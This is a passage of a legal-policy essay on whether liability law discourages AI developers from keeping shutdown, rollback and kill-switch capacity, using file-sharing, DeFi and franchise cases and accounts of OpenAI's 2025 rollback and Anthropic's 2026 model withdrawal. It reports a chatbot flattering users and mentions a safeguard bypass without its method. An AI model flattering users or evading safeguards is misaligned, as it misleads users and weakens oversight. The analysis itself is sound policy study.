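That limit left a careful company with much the same incentive as before, because it could still leave out filters and kill switches as long as it didn't advertise to infringers or write incriminating emails. In his 2006 guide, which took account of *Grokster*, von Lohmann warned developers about their marketing and customer support but still told them to give up control. The trial court later found that StreamCast had induced infringement, but it is hard to treat this as a punishment for decentralization alone, given the earlier evidence about the company's advertising and internal messages.

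Applied to AI, *Grokster* would do little to discourage a developer who had an innocent explanation from leaving out shutdown capacity. It would matter more if an engineer had proposed a rollback system and a manager had replied that the company was safer in court without one.

### Picker's duty to keep designing

Three months before the Supreme Court's decision, the law professor Picker (2005), in *Rewinding Sony*, proposed a rule aimed directly at companies that give up control. The title refers to a 1984 case in which the Court protected Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder. It held that a company was not liable merely for selling a product that some people used to infringe copyright, if the product was capable of substantial lawful uses.

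Sony couldn't change a Betamax after selling it. Picker pointed out that newer products, such as the TiVo recorder, regularly contacted their makers and received new software. TiVo had used this connection to add copy protection to machines already in people's homes. A maker that cut the connection had made a design choice, and the *Napster* decision had given file-sharing companies a reason to make it. Picker compared a product without the connection to a virus released by someone who can't distribute the antidote.

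He also doubted that the companies had given up as much control as they said. StreamCast originally used the same underlying software as Grokster and another company, KaZaa. After it fell out with KaZaa, an upgrade spread to Grokster's and KaZaa's users that cut StreamCast's users off from both networks, so someone in the industry could evidently shut people out when there was a commercial reason.

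Under Picker's rule, a company that gives up control would face a stricter test than Sony did in the Betamax case, perhaps one that made it liable if infringement was the product's main use. A company that keeps control would get the more lenient Betamax test, but would have to keep changing the product to reduce infringement, at least where the changes were worth their cost.

The second duty matters because a lenient test gives a company no reason to improve an already lawful product. Picker imagined a product that produced $10 million in benefits and $100 of harm. If a $5 change would prevent the harm, the company ought to make it, but the Betamax rule would never require it to.

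His rule resembles the proposal to judge developers by the shutdown capacity they should have had, and it adds a reward for keeping control. Suppose, in the earlier model, that a developer without shutdown capacity has a 0.8 chance of liability, and that a more lenient test lowers the chance to 0.5 for a developer with it. The developer would expect to pay $40 million a year in damages without the capacity and $15 million with it, so it would be willing to spend up to $25 million a year on a system that prevents only $20 million of harm. A reward that large would get developers to build shutdown capacity, but possibly too much of it.

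Courts could undo the reward for keeping control through the orders they issue. Picker warned against immediately shutting down a service just because its owner had kept enough control to improve it. The judge in *Napster* had demanded perfect filters, although the last few improvements usually cost the most. A developer with a rollback system will regret building it if it risks being ordered to withdraw its model until the model never gives dangerous advice, while a developer without one faces no similar risk.

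Judge Posner, who wrote the *Flaminio* opinion on repairs, had already moved toward a duty of this kind in a 2003 case about another file-sharing service, Aimster. He wrote that a service with substantial infringing uses had to show that eliminating or greatly reducing them would have been disproportionately costly. Aimster encrypted its users' traffic and said that it therefore couldn't know what they were copying, which the court treated as deliberate blindness.

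### Copyright law in 2026

The Supreme Court has since moved away from a general duty to intervene. In March 2026 it overturned a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. A company isn't liable merely because it knew about an infringer and could have disconnected them.

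Vicarious liability remains, so control can still matter when a company profits directly from infringement. The appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because Cox charged customers the same monthly fee whatever they did online.

The decision may reduce the fear that control creates liability, but it also weakens a rule that rewarded companies for using their control. Since 1998, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has protected online services from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Services that store users' material generally also have to remove infringing files when copyright owners report them. Both conditions require a company to keep some power over its users.

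Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that internet providers would now have little reason to meet those conditions. A company that faces almost no liability doesn't need protection from it. Her objection complicates any proposal to encourage shutdown capacity by making developers harder to sue, because reducing liability removes a reason to avoid control but can also remove a reason to use it.

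### Handing a trading platform to its users

In decentralized finance, people lend and trade through programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, instead of through a bank. The company bZeroX ran a program that let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 its founders transferred control to a group, later named Ooki DAO, whose members held the project's digital tokens and voted on its decisions.

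One founder told members that after the transfer, the founders would be unable to do anything if regulators asked them to comply. This is even more direct evidence of motive than von Lohmann's advice, because it comes from someone explaining their own decision to give up control. However, the founder was trying to escape rules on registration and customer checks, not claims by injured people.

Transferring control did not prevent liability. In September 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined the company and its founders $250,000 for the period before the transfer. It also sued Ooki DAO, arguing that the token holders who voted had formed an association and were running the business themselves now that they had control. The DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 a federal judge entered a default judgment against it, with a penalty of about $644,000.

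Giving up control helped the developers of Tornado Cash in one respect. The service makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, and its developers had permanently given up the power to change some of its programs. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the programs nobody could alter were not "property" that the sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

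The decision concerned one sanctions statute and did not hold that developers escape responsibility for releasing a program they can't stop. It does show that giving up control completely can put a system outside a particular legal power. Transferring control to a group of voters may only change whom the regulator sues.

### Franchises

A franchisor such as Domino's licenses its brand to independent restaurant owners. Courts often decide whether the franchisor is liable for harm the owners cause by looking at how much it controls their work. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the Supreme Court of California held that the company was not liable for a supervisor's alleged sexual harassment of an employee at a franchise. Domino's set detailed standards for the business, but the owner hired, supervised and disciplined the staff.

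A franchisor could respond to this rule by leaving staff safety to its franchisees. But it would have a reason to leave daily management to them even without the rule, because an owner on the spot can supervise employees more cheaply than a distant head office can. The rule alone doesn't show whether avoiding liability or saving money matters more.

A franchisor also can't give up control altogether. Customers buy from a chain because they expect the same pizza everywhere, and under American trademark law a company that licenses its brand without controlling quality can lose its rights to the brand. The *Patterson* rule suits franchisors because it lets them control standards without taking on responsibility for every employment decision.

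### When giving up control paid

The cases differ in how cheaply a company could give up control, whether it could still make money afterwards, and how the law responded.

| | Cost of giving up control | Income without control | How the law responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online forums | Low | Yes for CompuServe, less certain for Prodigy | Section 230 removed the penalty for moderating |
| File sharing | Low for new software | Yes, from advertising | *Grokster* punished companies that promoted infringement |
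| bZeroX | Low | The program could still charge fees | The regulator pursued both the founders and the token holders |
| Franchises | High | Little | Courts protected limited control, and trademark law required some |

Companies had most to gain from giving up control when they lost little by it and could still make money. This was true of the file-sharing companies Grokster and StreamCast, which could keep sending advertisements to their users without running the kind of index that had made Napster liable. A franchisor that gave up control would lose a lot and could not keep making money.

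A company that sells access to a hosted AI model is closer to the franchisor. Its servers produce every answer, so it can't give up control of the model without giving up the service. Picker made the same observation about TiVo and antivirus programs, which would soon be worth little without their makers' updates. The company would also easily meet the *Napster* test, since it can block users by closing their accounts.

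The comparison is less reassuring for individual tools. Prodigy could have removed its emergency delete function and still kept its bulletin boards and subscribers. A hosted AI developer could likewise keep its service but leave out tools it seldom needs, such as a fast way to suspend agents, and its customers might not notice.

A developer that publishes its model's weights is much more like a file-sharing company. It loses almost nothing at release by giving up control, and it can still earn money by hosting its own copy or selling related services, as von Lohmann suggested to file-sharing developers when he recommended open-source software. Developers also have many reasons besides liability for choosing between hosted and open release.

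His advice to abandon user agreements could also apply to AI developers. Some developers publish weights under a license that forbids dangerous uses and lets them terminate a user's rights. Copyright owners had argued that such terms proved a software company had control over its customers. If courts accepted a similar argument about AI, a developer could reduce its legal risk by dropping the restrictions. The restrictions can't stop a copy from running, but they may discourage honest users from misusing it.

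How the law would respond to open release is much harder to predict. Under *Grokster*, a developer could be liable if its own messages showed that it published a model to help people misuse it, or perhaps to avoid having to stop them. A court that followed Picker would apply a stricter test to any developer that had chosen to give up control. *Van Loon* supports the opposite approach, at least for government powers that depend on someone owning or controlling the software. A developer has to decide whether to publish the weights without being sure which approach a court would take, and it can't recover them if the court follows Picker.

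## What AI developers have built and why

Von Lohmann told file-sharing developers in writing to leave out kill switches and automatic updates. If fear of liability has influenced AI developers in a similar way, it might show up in missing or unused tools, or in what companies tell courts and investors. The public evidence for this is weak, and most of it has other plausible explanations.

### What was missing when nothing stopped a system

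Perez's study of 1,400 incidents in the AI Incident Database is the broadest evidence on missing tools. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified the incidents independently. Perez removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

The system was stopped in 241 of these. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its own product, accounted for 76 stops, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Microsoft made one of the private decisions in 2016, when it withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of the chatbot's first racist and antisemitic posts.

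In the other 972 incidents, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped it but didn't. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but would have required something that was missing. Perez called the gap technical if stopping the system would have required new technology, as with a security robot in a shopping mall that ran into a small child because it couldn't detect the hazard in time. He called the gap legal if the means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to require their use. His example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It influenced bail and sentencing for years despite documented errors and racial skew, and the courts that heard challenges to it did not halt it.

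The table divides the 632 incidents in two ways, first by type of harm and then by how independently the system acted.

| | Legal gap | Technical gap | Share technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 8% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 10% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 17% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 80% |
| Systems that only return an output | 467 | 71 | 13% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 42% |
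| Agents | 5 | 30 | 86% |

Overall, legal gaps outnumbered technical ones by 506 to 126, which suggests that missing tools are usually the smaller problem. But the drain case involves physical harm, and in that category technical gaps outnumbered legal ones. Of the 51 technical gaps in the category, 18 involved chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. These are the study's closest incidents to a chatbot recommending a poisonous mixture.

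The result for agents is less informative about AI developers than it looks, because Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents. These account for 23 of the 30 technical gaps, and only six gaps involve software agents of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

The study also can't show how often developers patch their systems. Under Perez's rules, a patch or withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. He would probably record no stop for the woman in the drain case, even though the developer's filter protected every later user. The database also catalogs things that went wrong, so a developer that quietly prevents a harm is unlikely to appear in it.

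Some of the classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where they agreed and changed five. He has no measure of agreement on whether a gap was legal or technical. The split between the two depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms as legal gaps. He acknowledges that another reader might call many of them technical, because nobody can reliably screen such material in advance.

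Perez did not record why anything was missing, which is the study's main limit on the question of liability. The robot's maker may have lacked the technology, the money or the interest. A maker that left out a stop on its lawyer's advice would have received the same code. The 340 unused stops are just as hard to interpret, because the developer was not always the party that could have used them, and the study doesn't cover why they went unused.

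### OpenAI's rollback in April 2025

OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o over about five days, counting from the start of its release on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The company first changed the system prompt late on Sunday, then began a rollback on Monday that reached users in stages. On April 29, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

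The rollback took only about one of the five days, so a faster rollback system could have saved at most a day. OpenAI spent most of the remaining time discovering that something was wrong. According to the company, some expert testers had thought before the release that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so the company released the update anyway. None of the automated tests measured flattery, and one that did might have prevented the episode altogether.

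In line with that diagnosis, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, let volunteers try some updates early, and test more thoroughly for flattery. It did not promise faster rollbacks. That omission could reflect a fear of creating evidence of control, but the timeline explains it at least as well, since speed had not been the main problem.

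OpenAI's account of its chatbot's flattery is hard to reconcile with a strong fear that fast patching will be treated as proof of control. OpenAI wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", and described how its training choices had probably produced the flattery. A company preparing to argue that users steer its chatbot would have had good reason to leave out both. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates in future, although announcements can alert people who might sue.

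But OpenAI published this in May 2025, nearly four months before the parents in *Raine* sued it over their son's death, and its lawyers may be more cautious now. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised features to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. A defense lawyer could later cite such features to argue that users shape the answers, but OpenAI listed them among its responses to the flattery, and nothing in the statement suggests a legal motive.

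### Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under much greater outside pressure. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon reported it to the White House on a Thursday night. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next day's events. Officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

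The shutdown therefore took less than five hours from the written order, or about nine from the call. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) includes a copy of Anthropic's notice to customers timestamped 12:50 a.m. on June 13, which would be 8:50 p.m. on June 12 in Washington if the site uses Coordinated Universal Time.

Anthropic could remove two models while leaving its others running. But customers also reached the two models through cloud companies, so Anthropic couldn't cut off all access alone. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). A developer that sells through distributors needs a contact at each one who can act outside business hours.

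Restoring the models took much longer than withdrawing them. Some American organizations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

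Anthropic said in a statement on the night of the withdrawal that it was obeying the order but disagreed with it. The company had seen the technique reveal only a few minor software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow bypass. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios there would have been no order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the model or pause access.

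The delay before the withdrawal therefore seems to have come from a disagreement about the danger, not from slow tools or fear of being sued. The episode is also weak evidence of how developers respond to the control inference, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever its lawyers thought a withdrawal might prove. It might act differently after an ordinary complaint.

### Other reasons to keep the tools

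Both companies would have had reasons to be able to change their models even if nobody could ever sue them. A developer that releases several versions of a model a year needs a way to move users from one to another, and can use many of the same systems to move them back. OpenAI also gives new versions to a small share of users first and compares the results, which requires control over who receives which version.

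Misuse is another strong reason. Anthropic required customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and admitted that the policy had "real costs for us with customers". This is some evidence against the worry that developers will keep fewer records, because Anthropic chose to keep more despite the drawbacks. But Anthropic needs logs of customers' requests to catch attackers, whereas a record of a manager rejecting a rollback would mostly help claimants.

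Government pressure led Anthropic to make further promises after the June order. It said it would create a team to watch around the clock for reports of new bypasses. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that someone was using to attack a power grid, it would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also promised to notify the government of significant bypasses and share the new safeguards for testing.

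Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. Under its proposal, the rating depends on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The companies want the scale to help them decide what to fix first. A court could one day use something similar to decide whether a developer had responded fast enough, which would make it easier to judge developers by the capacity they should have had. Anthropic published its criteria in some detail, though a developer worried about being judged this way might prefer a vaguer scale.

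Customers want dangerous faults fixed, but they also want the models they rely on to keep working. After the withdrawal, Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised companies to review how deeply they had built AI models into their operations and how they would keep their businesses running. Investors had a similar concern. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its planned share sale.

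An AI system that is easy to switch off can therefore cost its developer money even if no one is injured or sues. This makes it harder to tell why a developer lacks shutdown tools. If a developer has no quick way to suspend its agents, its managers might have feared lawsuits, but they might equally have feared losing customers or receiving government orders.

### Published weights

Developers give up the most control over a model when they publish its weights, and in July 2026 several of them argued publicly about doing so. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. The immediate cause was the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models.

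Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a post published by Anthropic (2026), Amodei denied wanting a ban and agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He also wrote that open-weight models can carry more risk than closed ones, because developers struggle to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He wanted governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

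Critics suspected a commercial motive. One quoted by The Next Web wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". A commercial motive is plausible, since a company that sells access to a hosted model gains little from free alternatives. It would also explain why Google and OpenAI, which signed the letter, still offer their best-known chatbots as hosted services. If they mainly wanted to avoid liability, they would have more reason to publish those models and let others run them.

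Amodei did not mention liability as a reason to keep weights closed, and it is not among the arguments he attributed to the letter. This is only weak evidence that liability plays no part, because developers influenced by it are the least likely to say so. A company lobbying in Washington would hardly write that it publishes weights because doing so makes it harder for victims to prove which model hurt them, even if a lawyer had made Ramakrishnan's argument to its board.

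The reasons in the letter would lead some developers to publish weights under any liability rule. At most, the legal advantage could change a decision that was already close, and nobody could detect that from a public letter.

### Models that customers run

A developer can also lose control of its model by installing it on a customer's own network. Anthropic installed Claude on the Pentagon's network, and in 2026 the two argued in court over whether Anthropic still had any power over the model.

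The dispute began with a contract negotiation over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or subvert a military system. In a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war if it thought the military had crossed the company's "red lines". A person injured by an AI system might want its developer to have the same ability to disable or change it.

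Anthropic answered that it had no such tools. At a court hearing covered by S&P Global, its lawyer said the company could not alter Claude or cut off access once the model was on government systems, and the government's lawyer did not dispute this. Anthropic repeated the argument in a filing to an appeals court, according to Newsday (2026). Axios reported that the company said in the filing that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch" for it.

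In this case Anthropic told a court that it lacked control, and it stood to benefit if the court agreed. Its argument resembles the one the drain developer makes about its users. But Anthropic was trying to escape a label that threatened its business with the government, not a claim for compensation, and the reports do not suggest that it gave up control with a lawsuit in mind. The customer had its own reasons to want a model that no supplier could switch off.

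The case complicates the proposal to judge developers by the control they should have had. If Claude gave dangerous advice on such a network, an injured person could argue that a reasonable developer would have kept a way to stop the model. Anthropic could reply that the customer would not have accepted this. A court might then ask whether the customer had its own way to stop the model, and whether Anthropic had helped build it. If courts did not ask this, a developer and a powerful customer could agree to an arrangement that left neither able to stop the model.

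### Looking for liability in the record

Anthropic's managers and lawyers clearly think about liability. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus, the document that describes a business to potential investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The company warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to more safety incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation.

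Anthropic also warned that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable legal claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company was unsure who would be responsible for an agent's actions and how far its contracts would protect it.

These warnings support the premise that developers know they may be sued and don't know how courts will treat control, which is one part of the argument that the inference discourages shutdown capacity. They don't show that developers build less of it as a result. A company worried about claims over its agents could build better ways to stop those agents, since fewer injuries mean fewer claims. Neither news report describes Anthropic as choosing more or less control for legal reasons. Lawyers also write risk factors broadly so that investors can't later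 complain they weren't warned, which makes the length of the list a poor guide to what worries managers most.

The tools that OpenAI and Anthropic used count against the strongest version of the argument. If treating fast patching as proof of control stopped developers from building basic shutdown capacity, neither company could have withdrawn a model used by millions of people within a day or so, and neither would have described the process so openly. But both are large companies under constant public scrutiny, with hosted models they could hardly deny controlling. A small company that adds its own filters to a rented model has a better chance of denying control, and it seldom publishes an account of its rollbacks.

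Even at the large companies, liability may have had an effect that outsiders can't see. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had once proposed a system that could complete a rollback in six hours instead of 24, and a lawyer had advised against it. The public history of April 2025 would be the same. Outsiders also can't tell why Anthropic lacked a nationality check. The company may have considered it too expensive or intrusive, or no one may have thought of it before the order arrived.

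To learn why a company didn't build a tool, outsiders would need to see rejected budget requests, or messages weighing the tool's usefulness against how much it would help people with claims against the company. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over some of these documents, but usually not its lawyers' confidential advice, which is where a warning about rollback tools would most likely be.
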